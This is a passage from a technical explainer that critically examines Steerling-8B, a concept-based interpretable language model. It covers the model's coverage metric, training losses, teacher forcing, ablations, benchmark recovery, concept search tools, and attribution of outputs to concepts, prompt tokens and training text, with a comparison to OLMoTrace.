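$$\frac{|N_y| + |D_y|}{|N_y| + |D_y| + |R_y|}$$

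In the "loan" example, the named concepts contribute 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9, the discovered concept 0.6 and the residual 0.3. The score is (1.9 + 0.6) / 2.8, or 0.89. Steerling-8B's average is close to this at 87.6 percent, which leaves 12.4 percent for the residual. The software page calls the residual a "small correction term".

The score adds the shares of named and discovered concepts together, so very different models can get the same score. A model would score 0.88 if named concepts supplied 80 percent of the total and discovered concepts 8 percent, and also if those shares were reversed.

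A more serious weakness is that the formula compares the sizes of the parts without their signs. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a logit, the discovered ones subtract 5, and the residual adds 1. The concepts cancel out, so the logit is 1, the same as the residual alone would produce. Yet the score is 10/11, or 0.91, as if the concepts accounted for almost the whole prediction.

Within each group, positive and negative contributions can cancel, because the formula adds them before it removes the sign. If the +5 and the −5 both came from named concepts, the score would be 0, compared with 0.91 when they come from different groups.

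The two groups may sometimes cancel in Steerling-8B, because Guide Labs trains the discovered concepts to supply whatever the named concepts leave out of the hidden state. Where the named concepts push a word's prediction too far in one direction, the discovered ones can reduce the error by pushing it the other way. The average score alone can't show how often this happens. A more informative measure would also report the net contribution of all concepts, which is 0 in the example with +5 and −5.

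In a separate check, Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is somewhat reassuring, because removing it should have done much more damage if the concepts usually cancelled each other and the residual determined the outcome. But several of the benchmarks Guide Labs uses only involve choosing among a few listed answers, so they could miss a loss of quality in longer texts. The check also leaves both groups of concepts in place, so it can't show how well the model would do with the named concepts alone.

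## Training the model to use its concepts

The residual makes up for any mistake in the concepts, so Steerling-8B could predict text well even if its concept activations were wrong. Training therefore has to make the activations match their labels and make the output head depend on those activations. Guide Labs adds three losses to the usual prediction loss. During training it also alters the sum in the concept layer by replacing the predicted concepts with the labelled ones and deleting parts of the residual.

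### Four losses

Madsen and colleagues add up four losses at each ordinary training step:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_i L_{\text{indep}}$$

The prediction loss $L_{\text{pred}}$ trains the model to fill in blanks. The concept loss compares the named concepts that the model detects with the Atlas labels. The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to represent what the named ones leave out, and the independence loss penalises overlap between the two groups. All three weights $\lambda$ are 1.

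Without the prediction loss, the model might recognise finance but be unable to write a sentence about it. But this loss does little to make the concepts accurate, because the residual compensates for their errors.

### Learning from labels for whole chunks

An Atlas label applies to a whole chunk, but the model computes a separate activation at every token. The concept loss therefore needs a rule for combining the activations. If $k_t$ is a concept's activation at token $t$, the rule gives the probability that the concept appears at least once:

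$$k^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t}(1 - k_t)$$

Suppose the activations of "Dessert" at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The probability that the concept is absent from all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so the probability for the chunk is 0.64. The loss is 0.45 if the chunk has the label "Dessert" and 1.02 if it doesn't. One clear detection is enough to give the chunk a high probability, whereas a simpler rule that required "Dessert" at every token would teach the model to detect it at "shopping" as well.

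Many faint activations can also produce a high probability for the chunk. If "Dessert" has an activation of only 0.01 at each of 150 tokens, the probability is about 0.78. Such faint activations would hardly affect what the finished model writes, because only the 32 named concepts with the highest activations count at each position. A low concept loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a concept is strongly active anywhere in the chunk.

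The way the loss adjusts the model works against this outcome. For a labelled concept, the push on the score $s_t$ behind each activation is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t} = \frac{1-k^{\text{chunk}}}{k^{\text{chunk}}}\,k_t$$

The push is proportional to the activation. In the example with three tokens, the token at 0.5 gets a push five times as strong as the token at 0.1, so small differences tend to grow until a few tokens stand out. But if all the activations are equally faint, the loss pushes them all equally, and any difference has to come from the text.

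For concepts without a label, the average activation has to be below about 0.00007 to bring the probability for a 150-token chunk below 1 percent. This strict rule suppresses false detections, but also correct detections of concepts that the Atlas annotator missed.

The June 2026 version of the technical report applies the rule to all tokens in a chunk. The August version applies it only to the blanked tokens, which are the only ones the model has to predict. The chunk's probability then depends on the number of blanks. If the concept's activation is 0.01 at every token, a 150-token chunk gets a probability of 0.26 with 30 blanks and 0.70 with 120. The words that express the concept may also not be among the blanks. If "ice cream" is visible and only "stopped by" is blank, the loss rewards the model for activating "Dessert" at "stopped by". An active "Dessert" concept may therefore mean only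 that the surrounding passage is about desserts.

The August version also averages the loss over all 33,732 named concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk, so the reported value of 0.002 is hard to interpret. If a chunk has ten labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would already score about 0.0027. The detection AUC of 96.2 percent is better evidence that the model recognises its concepts. This averaged loss is also much smaller than the prediction loss, which ended at 2.72, so a weight of 1 doesn't necessarily give the labels as much influence as the text.

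### Giving the remainder to the discovered concepts

The discovered concepts have no labels, so their training target is whatever the labelled concepts leave over. If $S$ is the set of concepts in the chunk's labels and $K_i$ is the vector of concept $i$, the labelled sum and the target are

$$\hat{k}^{\text{GT}} = \sum_{i \in S} K_i \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{u}^{\text{GT}} = h - \hat{k}^{\text{GT}}$$

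The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between this target and the sum of discovered concepts, averaged over the blanked positions. Suppose the hidden state at one position is (3, 1) and the only labelled concept is "finance", whose vector is (2, 0). The target is then (3, 1) − (2, 0) = (1, 1). If the discovered concepts add up to (1, 0.5), the loss at that position is 0.25. Only this loss directly trains the discovered concepts to represent what the residual would otherwise carry.

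The target assumes that the model detects the named concepts perfectly. If the model gives "finance" an activation of 0.5 when it writes text, the named part is only (1, 0), and the residual grows from (0, 0.5) to (1, 0.5). The residual then contains the errors of both the named and the discovered concepts, even though the discovered concepts may be well trained.

During the main training run, every token in a chunk has all the chunk's labels. The labelled sum is therefore the same at "long", "day" and "ice", and can't help the model choose a different word at each position. The discovered concepts and the residual have to supply that information. This suggests that the named concepts mostly account for what a passage is about, while much of the choice between individual words depends on the other two.

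### Keeping the two groups apart

Even with an accurate reconstruction, the discovered concepts may duplicate information from the named ones. An explanation might then credit half of a word's score to "finance" and half to a discovered concept that also tracks finance. The independence loss discourages this by checking whether the two sums rise and fall together over many positions:

$$L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(B-1)}\,\lVert \Psi^\top \Phi \rVert_F^2$$

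Here $\Phi$ holds the named sums at $B$ positions and $\Psi$ holds the discovered sums, each with its average subtracted, and $d$ is 4,096. The product compares every number in one sum with every number in the other, about 16.8 million pairs. The loss squares the results and adds them up. Training on this loss adjusts only the discovered sums and leaves the named concepts fixed. The penalty in Ismail's image generators instead measured the angle between two vectors for the same image.

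This loss detects only linear dependence, where one number tends to rise or fall steadily with another. Suppose a number in the named sum is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and a number in the discovered sum is its square. The named number determines the discovered one, but the two have zero covariance, so the loss is zero.

Madsen and colleagues argue that linear independence is exactly what concept attribution requires, because the concept layer adds its parts and the output head is linear. This is a reasonable argument for dividing up a logit, but the discovered concepts may still contain information about the named ones, which matters when removing a topic from the model's output entirely. The loss also has no natural scale, since it grows with the length of the vectors and, where the groups overlap, with the number of positions in the batch. Loss values are therefore comparable only when measured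 in the same way.

### Making the output head depend on the concepts

Early in training, the heads that compute the activations are unreliable, and an output head that relied on them would learn from noise. Later, the prediction loss may push an activation to carry useful information that its label doesn't mention (concept leakage). Guide Labs addresses both problems with teacher forcing. During training, it feeds the output head the labelled sum $\hat{k}^{\text{GT}}$, with a set probability, instead of the sum the model predicted.

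In one version of the original concept bottleneck, Koh and colleagues always trained the final step on the true concepts. A language model trained this way would be unprepared for use, because text it has yet to write has no concept labels. Guide Labs therefore always used the labels only for the first 15 percent of the main run, or about 180 billion tokens. It then lowered the probability of using them along a curve to 50 percent at the midpoint and kept it there.

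For the discovered concepts, which have no labels, the substitute is the target $h - \hat{k}^{\text{GT}}$. Guide Labs always used it for the first quarter of the run and then lowered the probability steadily to 50 percent at the end. When both substitutions apply, the two parts add up exactly to the hidden state:

$$\hat{k}^{\text{GT}} + (h - \hat{k}^{\text{GT}}) = h$$

So the output head starts out with the same input as in an ordinary model and gets used to the predicted concepts by degrees.

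Residual dropout randomly sets part of the residual to zero, which makes the output depend more on the model's own concept predictions. In the earlier "loan" example, the residual kept the logit at 2.8 even when the activation of "finance" was wrong. If dropout removed the whole residual, the logit would fall to 2.5 with the correct activation and to 1.0 with the wrong one, so the prediction loss would penalise the mistake.

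The dropout rate in the main run was only 10 percent, so most of the residual still reached the output head. Dropout can raise coverage, but it doesn't protect against leakage, because it rewards any combination of concepts that can replace the residual, whether or not each concept matches its label.

### Tests on a smaller model

Guide Labs chose several of its settings with ablations, experiments that change one part of a design at a time. The test model had about 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 20 or 30 billion tokens (Madsen and colleagues give both figures). HellaSwag, the ability measure in the table, tests whether a model can choose the most plausible of four continuations of a text.

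| Change to the model | Effect on ability | Effect on the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the residual | HellaSwag falls from about 0.36 to 0.31 | Coverage is 100 percent by definition |
| Let forcing of named concepts fall to zero | None visible | Label alignment stalls near 2.6 instead of reaching about 3.7 |
| Let forcing of discovered concepts fall to zero | Slightly worse | Coverage slightly higher |
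| Factorise the discovered concepts' vectors | None visible | Coverage falls from about 90 to 80 percent |
| Use five discovered concepts per named one instead of three | None or slightly worse | None visible |
| Increase the share of blanks over time instead of choosing it uniformly | Slightly lower prediction loss | No lasting effect |

Random guessing would score 0.25 on HellaSwag, so removing the residual erased nearly half of the model's lead over chance. Yet removing it from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The residual may matter more during training than afterwards, though the two tests also used models of very different sizes.

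The teacher-forcing result shows that a model can have good ability scores without learning meaningful concepts. Without the 50 percent floor, the model predicted text equally well, but the words its concepts promoted fitted their labels much less closely. This is probably because forcing adds the vector for "Dessert" at every position in chunks labelled "Dessert", so the prediction loss can adjust the vector to promote words that are unusually common in those chunks. When the model uses its own activations, detection errors weaken this connection.

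None of these ablations removed the concept, reconstruction or independence loss, or changed its weight, so the case for each loss rests mainly on the reasoning behind it. Ismail's image generators provide some indirect evidence, since control over attributes got worse without the overlap penalty, but that penalty had a different form. Outsiders would need their own training code to run the missing ablations, because Guide Labs released only the code for running the model.

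The small tests also used a residual dropout rate of 30 percent, three times the rate in the full run. According to Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), the separation of the two concept groups depends mostly on model size, and label alignment depends mostly on the amount of training text, so a short test on a small model is weak evidence of how either will turn out in a full run.

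### The full run

The main run processed 1.2 trillion tokens on 320 Nvidia A100 graphics processors in about 21 days. About 84 percent of the corpus came from one collection of web text, and nearly half of that collection was synthetic question-and-answer versions of web pages. The rest of the corpus was mostly code, research papers and mathematics. The training loss did not diverge, and Guide Labs never had to intervene to keep the run stable.

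Guide Labs saved and tested a copy of the model after every 50 billion tokens. Its HellaSwag score rose and stayed near its peak. But its score on MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, peaked around the midpoint of training and then fell by about a quarter, to 29.8 percent. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent. The score on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous references, also declined. Guide Labs expected some of the problems to correct themselves, so it continued training to the planned end.

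Guide Labs later traced the decline to the growing share of blanks. For the full run, it had used a schedule that raised the typical share from 20 to 80 percent, which had done slightly better in the small tests. Each block of 64 tokens had its own share, and by the end a typical block showed only about 13 tokens. Both scores peaked as the typical share approached 50 percent.

A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Guide Labs trained two copies of the model on another 10 billion tokens each. MMLU rose to 41.6 percent in the copy trained with uniformly chosen shares of blanks, and fell to 28.0 percent in the copy trained with a typical share of 80 percent. But the second copy did slightly better on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems for schoolchildren (35.5 against 32.8 percent).

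The independence loss stayed near zero for the first two thirds of the run, then rose sharply to a peak of around 2.7. Guide Labs attributes the rise to heavy blanking combined with reduced teacher forcing, which made the output head depend more on predicted concepts. This explanation is based on timing, which fits only partly. Teacher forcing of the named concepts had already reached its minimum at the midpoint, well before the loss rose. The growing share of blanks and the continuing decline in teacher forcing of the discovered concepts fit better, but they changed together, so their effects can't be separated in this run.

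Coverage rose from 62 to 85 percent while the concept layer's two groups were becoming entangled, so the layer seemed to be improving if judged by coverage alone. Label alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of training and then fell to 3.73, even though the model kept seeing more text. The extra text evidently didn't outweigh the other changes, which included less forcing and more blanks.

Guide Labs discovered only at the end that the model was poor at mathematics and programming. It solved 14.0 percent of the GSM8K problems and 4.9 percent of those in HumanEval, a programming test. This failure had nothing to do with the concepts. Code and mathematics made up less than a tenth of the corpus, and Guide Labs could have corrected the mixture earlier if it had included these tests in its regular checks. The model also did not respond reliably to steering, which it had not been trained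 to do.

### The repair

Guide Labs then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens, a stage it calls mid-training. It first compared four mixtures of text in runs of 10 billion tokens. Code alone raised the HumanEval score to 6.1 percent but lowered the GSM8K score to 8.6 percent. A mixture heavy in mathematics raised GSM8K to 44.1 percent but improved MMLU less. Guide Labs chose the only mixture that improved all seven benchmarks. The final version was 48.5 percent web text, 20.5 percent code, 14.7 percent research papers and 10.7 percent mathematics.

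In the new stage, Guide Labs sampled the share of blanks uniformly. It also phased out teacher forcing, so that by the end the model relied entirely on its own concept predictions, as it must when it generates text. Guide Labs raised residual dropout to 30 percent so that predictions would depend more on the concepts, and included short phases of training with steering.

Ending the forcing required a change to the independence loss. In the main run, forcing often put the whole remainder of the hidden state in place of the discovered sum, so the penalty covered everything outside the named concepts. Once the model used only predicted concepts, the penalty would have covered the discovered sum alone, and the residual could have duplicated the named concepts freely. Guide Labs therefore used two penalties with half the weight each:

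$$\tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{indep}}(\hat{u}, \hat{k}) + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{indep}}(\varepsilon, \hat{k})$$

One keeps the discovered concepts apart from the named ones, and the other does the same for the residual.

| Measure | After the main run | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 29.8% | 46.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.0% | 44.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 48.4% | 52.3% |
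| HellaSwag (continuations of a text) | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 4.9% | 8.5% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.4% | 11.0% |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 |
| Concept contribution, or coverage | 0.851 | 0.876 |
| Label alignment (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 |

The repair clearly worked for MMLU and mathematics, but programming remained weak. The follow-up experiment on blanks is good evidence that the new schedule caused much of the recovery in MMLU. The other gains are harder to attribute to any one change, because Guide Labs changed the text, the forcing, the dropout and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) in the same run. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training usually improves predictions by itself.

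In the repair, the alignment score rose slightly even though teacher forcing fell to zero. The small test had suggested that dropping forcing would lower the score. The model apparently needs the labels while its concept vectors are forming, but can keep the meanings afterwards without them.

The separation between the two groups only partly recovered. The independence loss fell by 19 percent but remained far above its level in the first two thirds of the main run. In Guide Labs' smaller models, a similar final stage had cut this loss to between a third and a tenth of its starting value, although those starting values were much higher.

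The partial recovery didn't last through the next stage, in which Guide Labs trained the repaired model to follow instructions, using conversations it had also labelled with concepts. Coverage rose to 89.3 percent and label alignment to 3.81, but the independence loss rose to 2.863, well above its value before the repair. Madsen and colleagues correctly interpret this change as greater overlap, but they describe it as a decrease when their figures show an increase. They suggest that concepts are harder to predict in a conversation, where a reply may involve very different concepts from the question.

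## Searching the concepts and tracing an output to its sources

Steerling-8B has 134,928 concepts, so anyone who wants to understand or edit a text first has to find the few that matter for it. Between February and June 2026, Guide Labs launched three tools for exploring concepts. The output explorer and the chatbot Clarity show concepts in Steerling-8B's output, while the FineWeb Concept Atlas is a labelled collection of web text.

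### Three ways to look up concepts

| Tool | What the user does | What comes back | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output explorer (23 February 2026) | Picks an example and clicks a passage of the output | Influential prompt tokens, a ranked list of concepts, and a breakdown by training source | Public web page |
| FineWeb Concept Atlas (5 March 2026) | Looks up a concept in downloaded files | Passages of web text with that label | Public dataset |
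| Clarity (3 June 2026) | Writes a prompt and clicks a passage of the reply | The passage's concepts and similar training texts | By invitation |

The output explorer works only with examples that Guide Labs prepared. For each passage, Guide Labs ranks topics such as "Genetic alteration methodologies" together with tones such as "clinical". The breakdown by training source shows how the passage's concepts are distributed across collections such as Wikipedia, but it doesn't identify a particular article. Because the breakdown depends only on the concepts, a true passage about gene editing and a false one would get the same breakdown if they had the same concepts.

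The FineWeb Concept Atlas covers 14.9 million documents, split into 95.5 million chunks. Its reverse index lists the matching chunks for each concept, so a researcher who wants passages about blood transfusion protocols can look up that concept instead of guessing which words the passages contain. The index has 1.4 billion rows, about one for every label on every chunk. Monson (2026), in *FineWeb Atlas*, warns that the labels are noisier for rare concepts, so a search for an unusual topic is more likely to return irrelevant passages.

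Another file counts how often two concepts share a chunk. Monson reports 2.2 million chunks with both "Christianity" and "Religion". A high count doesn't necessarily mean that two concepts are related, because very common labels often appear together by chance. "Matter-of-fact" applies to 83.6 percent of chunks and "Informational" to 79.8 percent, so they would share about 67 percent of chunks even if they were unrelated. They share 76 percent, which is more than any other pair but only slightly more than expected by chance.

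The dataset has its own list of 16,790 concepts, so it can't serve as an index to Steerling-8B. Someone who finds a useful concept in it still has to check whether Steerling-8B has a similar one.

Clarity runs on the version of Steerling-8B that Guide Labs trained to follow instructions. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) ask it about the fauna of Africa. A panel lists the most common concepts in the whole chat, including wildlife. Clicking a passage narrows the list to that passage, and a separate view shows the most similar chunks of training text. Users can also search for a concept by name in the steering menu. Typing "marine" brings up several options, and Plant and Guo pick "Marine Sea Life" because its label seems to fit best. At launch, Clarity did not show which words of the prompt mattered, but Guide Labs planned to add this within months.

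People can also search the concepts of ordinary models, once someone has trained a sparse autoencoder and labelled its features. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) list semantic search among the current methods, along with browsing features individually and reading the texts that activate them most. They argue that discovering concepts among thousands of features is still hard with these methods, and they built an interactive tool to help. Steerling-8B's discovered concepts pose the same difficulty because, unlike its named concepts, they have no labels to search.

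### How a discovered concept gets its name

Guide Labs names discovered concepts by vocabulary projection, which lists the tokens whose scores a concept raises most. If the top tokens share a recognisable theme, that theme becomes the label. Guide Labs published 50 examples with about 18 tokens each, including these:

| Name | Some of the top tokens |
|---|---|
| British vs American English | favour, colour, analyse, maths, whilst |
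| Second-Person Pronouns Across Languages | you, vous, usted, Ihnen, você, thou |
| Month Names | January, October, May, Nikon, Modified |
| Negation Meets Commerce | hasn, wasn, businesses, supermarket, delicious |
| Encoding Failures (Mojibake) | � (twelve times), Looks, Having, Sure |

The first two names fit well. The tokens for "you" come from at least eight languages, although Guide Labs says six. It presents this list as evidence that the model learned these words have the same function. But the grouping may be due as much to the output head as to the concept. If the output head's rows for "you" and "vous" are similar, any concept that promotes one will also promote the other.

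The label "Month Names" describes the first twelve tokens in its list, but the remaining six include "Nikon", "Modified" and "Date". The concept may have more to do with date stamps on photographs and files than with the calendar. "Negation Meets Commerce" describes a mixture with no obvious theme.

The last concept in the table is probably misnamed. Guide Labs interprets it as broken Unicode, the garbled characters that appear when software reads text in the wrong encoding. But Steerling-8B's tokens are sequences of bytes, and a single emoji takes up several bytes, so some tokens contain only part of a character, which software displays as �. The twelve entries that look identical must be different tokens, so most of them are probably fragments of valid characters. The list also contains an invisible character that often accompanies emoji, which suggests that the concept is at least partly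 about emoji.

Some concepts overlap heavily. "However" appears in six of the 50 lists, under names ranging from "Formal Discourse Transitions" to "Emotional Discourse Starters". A researcher studying how the model expresses contrast would have to examine all six, and there may be more among the roughly 101,000 concepts that Guide Labs did not show.

Nearly all of the 50 examples concern grammar, punctuation or formatting. This makes sense because the Atlas labels are mostly topics, and the discovered concepts had to cover what those labels left out.

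For comparison, Guide Labs projected randomly chosen directions from three ordinary models and found no pattern in their top tokens. One direction in OLMo 2 13B promotes "Deborah", "recoil", "NPC" and "ajar". This supports the claim that arbitrary parts of an ordinary model are hard to read, but autoencoder features would have been a fairer comparison, since researchers train autoencoders to find readable patterns. Guide Labs also doesn't explain how it picked its own 50 examples.

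### How good the discovered concepts are

To compare all the named and discovered concepts, Guide Labs computed a score from three properties. Separation ($s$) measures how strongly a concept promotes particular tokens over the rest of the vocabulary. Concentration ($c$) measures whether that preference is focused on few tokens, and coherence ($h$) measures whether those tokens have similar meanings. The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

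$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/s + 1/c + 1/h}$$

A low value for any property pulls the score down sharply. A concept with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores only 0.25, although its ordinary average is 0.63. Scores centre on about 0.35 to 0.45 for named concepts and about 0.20 to 0.30 for discovered concepts, with substantial overlap.

Guide Labs suggests that discovered concepts score lower because they had no labels to learn from. There are at least two other possible reasons. A concept for British English could be easy to recognise but still score poorly on coherence, because words such as "colour", "maths" and "analyse" have unrelated meanings. Guide Labs also built all the discovered concepts' vectors from 256 shared patterns, which limits how precisely each vector can single out a few tokens.

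An LLM judge's ratings differed much less between the groups. On a scale of 0 to 10, it mostly rated both 7 to 8 for crispness (whether a concept picks out a specific idea) and 5 to 7 for usefulness. However, the judge saw each concept's label as well as its tokens. The labels of discovered concepts came from those same tokens, so a precise label could make a vague concept look crisp.

Guide Labs also plotted the concepts' vectors on a two-dimensional map, where the named and discovered concepts occupy separate regions. It takes this as confirmation that the two groups differ structurally. But some separation is to be expected regardless of what the concepts mean, because the discovered vectors, unlike the named ones, are all mixtures of the same 256 patterns.

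People have checked very few of the concepts. In the Atlas study, they rated word lists for 100 named concepts, or 0.3 percent of the total, and compared alternative names for 34 of them. Those word lists came from labelled text, so the study did not test the tokens that Steerling-8B's concepts promote. Guide Labs has not reported any human ratings of the discovered concepts. When one appears in an explanation, it is therefore safer to read its token list before trusting its name.

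### Tracing an answer to concepts

Guide Labs demonstrates all three kinds of attribution using the question about putting all one's savings into one stock. Steerling-8B's reply warns that doing so carries "systemic risk" and recommends diversifying. Madsen and colleagues trace one chunk of this reply.

To find the concepts behind the chunk, they add up each concept's contribution to every token in it. For named concept $i$, the total is

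$$\Gamma_i = \sum_{t} k_{i,t}\, K_i^\top W_{y_t}$$

Here $k_{i,t}$ is the concept's activation at position $t$, $K_i$ is its vector, and $W_{y_t}$ is the output head's row for the token written there. Suppose the chunk is "you face risk", and the concept "Risk and Danger" has activations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on the three words. If its effects on those words at full activation are 0.1, 0.4 and 2, the total is 0.02 + 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.02. The same calculation applies to discovered concepts. The concepts with the highest totals appear first.

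For the actual chunk, the top five were:

| Concept | What it probably reflects | Reported contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and Danger | The subject of the reply | 0.017 |
| Investing and Capital Markets | The subject of the reply | 0.011 |
| Retail Speculative Trading | The subject of the reply | 0.0094 |
| Small Number Representations | The wording "one stock" | 0.0085 |
| Second-Person Address | The use of "you" for the reader | 0.0064 |

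Madsen and colleagues give no unit for these numbers. If they are shares of the total, the five concepts together account for only about 5 percent. If they are contributions to logits, they are too small to change any word's probability noticeably. Either way, the list gives a plausible idea of the topic but leaves out most of what determined the words. A user would need to see many more concepts, and the residual, to judge how the model arrived at this wording.

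### Tracing an answer to the prompt

To estimate how far the logit of an output word would fall without "stock", Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients, a method that changes the blank token into the word in small steps. At each step it measures how the logit responds to a slight further change. If $T_{x^i}$ is the vector that represents prompt token $i$ at the model's input and $T_{\text{MASK}}$ is the vector for the blank, the score is

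$$\phi(x^i, y) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \big(T_{x^i} - T_{\text{MASK}}\big)^\top \nabla_{T^{(s)}}\, \ell_y$$

$$T^{(s)} = T_{\text{MASK}} + \frac{s}{S}\big(T_{x^i} - T_{\text{MASK}}\big)$$

$S$ is the number of steps, and $\nabla$ is the gradient of the logit $\ell_y$ at the current step. With $S = 5$, the method computes this gradient at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the way from the blank to the word.

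This largely corrects the error in the earlier example, where the logit of "risk" rose by 4 between the blank and half strength and then stayed flat, so the ordinary gradient was zero. With five steps, the slope is 8 at the first two and zero at the other three, so integrated gradients gives an average of 3.2. With 101 steps, it gives 3.96, close to the true effect of 4.

The model was trained on the two ends of the path, the blank and the word "stock", but never on a vector halfway between them. Madsen and colleagues write that the whole path consists of states from training, which is true only of those ends. The model could respond erratically to the mixtures in between, and the score would include that response. The blank is still a better starting point than a list of zeros.

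Blanking one word at a time would avoid the mixtures. The savings question has about ten tokens, so this would take only about ten extra runs of the model, but a 1,000-token prompt would take 1,000. Integrated gradients can score all the tokens in one series of steps if it changes them together, though the score for "stock" then also depends on how the model responds to partly blanked versions of the other words.

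Testing words one at a time can also give misleading results. If either "savings" or "stock" is enough to keep the logit of "risk" at 5, blanking only one of them changes nothing, so both words score zero, even though blanking both might lower the logit a lot. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a word was irrelevant, because another word may have made up for its absence.

### Tracing an answer to training text

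Searching for similar training texts requires a second model and a large index. The procedure has five steps:

1. While labelling the training corpus, an embedding model turns each of about 11 billion chunks into a list of 1,024 numbers, which Guide Labs stores.
2. When a user asks about a chunk of output, Steerling-8B processes it again, and the software averages its internal lists over all the tokens. The result has 4,096 numbers.
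3. A translator network with about 15 million parameters converts this result into the embedding model's format of 1,024 numbers.
4. The software looks for the stored lists that point in the most similar direction.
5. The user sees the matching training texts, their similarity scores and the addresses of their sources.

To train the translator, Guide Labs gives it Steerling-8B's list for a chunk and compares its output $\hat{e}$ with the embedding model's own list $e^*$ for the same chunk. The loss is

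$$L = 1 - \cos(\hat{e}, e^*)$$

This is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

The concept layer seems to play little part in this search. Step 2 combines the named concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual, which add up to the ordinary hidden state. If the software adds them, as the length of the result suggests, the query is the same as it would be without a concept layer. Developers could then build the same kind of search for an ordinary model if they had its training text. Madsen and colleagues argue that training on concepts still helps, because it places related texts closer together inside the model.

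Uncompressed, the 11 billion lists would fill about 45 terabytes. Guide Labs compresses each one from 4,096 bytes to 64, which shrinks the index to 808 gigabytes. The software also sorts the lists into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest to the query. Either step can make the search miss the best match.

To test the index, Guide Labs searched for 1,000 chunks that were already in it. Each search looked for the same chunk, which appeared among the first ten results 96.8 percent of the time. This shows that compression does little damage, but the test skips the translator, so it doesn't measure how accurately the translator converts Steerling-8B's lists. It also doesn't measure whether the results for new text are relevant.

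In the savings example, the top three results all have a similarity score of 0.96. One warns of the risk of missing the right moment to enter the market, another advises readers to take reasonable risks, and the third concerns someone with $500,000 in stocks who could invest another $500,000 with borrowed money. All three are about investment risk, but none of the displayed excerpts says that putting everything into one stock is dangerous, which is the reply's main point. A text can therefore score high when it has the same subject as the reply but doesn't give the same advice.

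### Similar text is not a cause

Guide Labs has described these results in increasingly cautious terms. In its February announcement, it promised to trace an output to the training data that "drove the output". In March, *Alignment Without Retraining* presented a search over all 11 billion chunks as a way to find "the specific training documents that shaped it". The June technical report calls the search "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

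The June description is the accurate one. To show that a document caused an output, researchers would have to retrain the model without that document and see whether the output changed. Influence functions estimate that change without retraining, but Madsen and colleagues consider the calculation infeasible for a model this large.

The training texts most similar to an output may not be the ones that influenced it most. If 10,000 web pages in the training data advise against putting all one's savings into a single stock, removing the most similar page would hardly change Steerling-8B's answer. The model could have learned to answer questions with numbered lists, as it does here, from texts about gardening, but a search for similar texts would be unlikely to return them. The search also returns the nearest texts for every output, including one that the model made up, so a user could easily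 mistake related sources beside a false statement for support.

### Searching for exact matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that searches a model's training data for identical wording instead of similar meaning. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest of these, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including text from the later training stages in which the model learned to follow instructions.

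The method relies on an index that sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that begins there. For each word in the model's reply, the software looks up where the text starting at that word would fall in this order. One of the two neighbouring entries must begin with the longest match, because alphabetical order puts texts with the same opening together. The software then discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

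Many of the remaining matches are common phrases, so the software selects the more distinctive ones by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeping the matches with the lowest products. For example, a match of three tokens that each make up one in 10,000 tokens of the training data has a product of $10^{-12}$. It ranks ahead of a match of five tokens that each make up one in 100, which has a product of $10^{-10}$. For a reply of 458 tokens, the average in the team's test, the software keeps 23 matches. It then shows the user up to ten documents for each match, ranked by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the reply.

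The search took 4.46 seconds on average over 98 conversations. An expert rated results from an earlier version of the settings, giving the first document from each search an average of 1.90 for relevance on a scale of 0 to 3. GPT-4o, used as a judge, gave that version 1.73 and the final one 1.82. Madsen and colleagues report no comparable ratings for Steerling-8B's search results.

OLMoTrace looks for exact wording, while Steerling-8B's search uses embeddings to find text with a similar meaning. The savings reply calls diversifying "a smart way to spread risks". OLMoTrace's method could find a page with those exact words, but would miss one that tells readers not to put all their eggs in one basket. An embedding search could find the second page, but a high similarity score wouldn't show that any of the reply's wording came from the training data. Guide Labs suggests using its search to detect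 copying from copyrighted works, but an exact match would be much stronger evidence of that.

Small changes to the wording can make exact matching fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace and another method on computer code in which some names had been changed. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. The other method compares sets of short fragments, so a changed name affects only some of them.

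Exact matches don't establish causes either, and Liu and colleagues also warn against treating the matching documents as evidence that the output is true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that matching works well for memorised facts but doesn't explain how a model combines several sources in a translation, a poem or a chain of reasoning. Steerling-8B's search has the same limitation because it compares the finished text with each training chunk separately.

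## Steering text by adding and removing concepts

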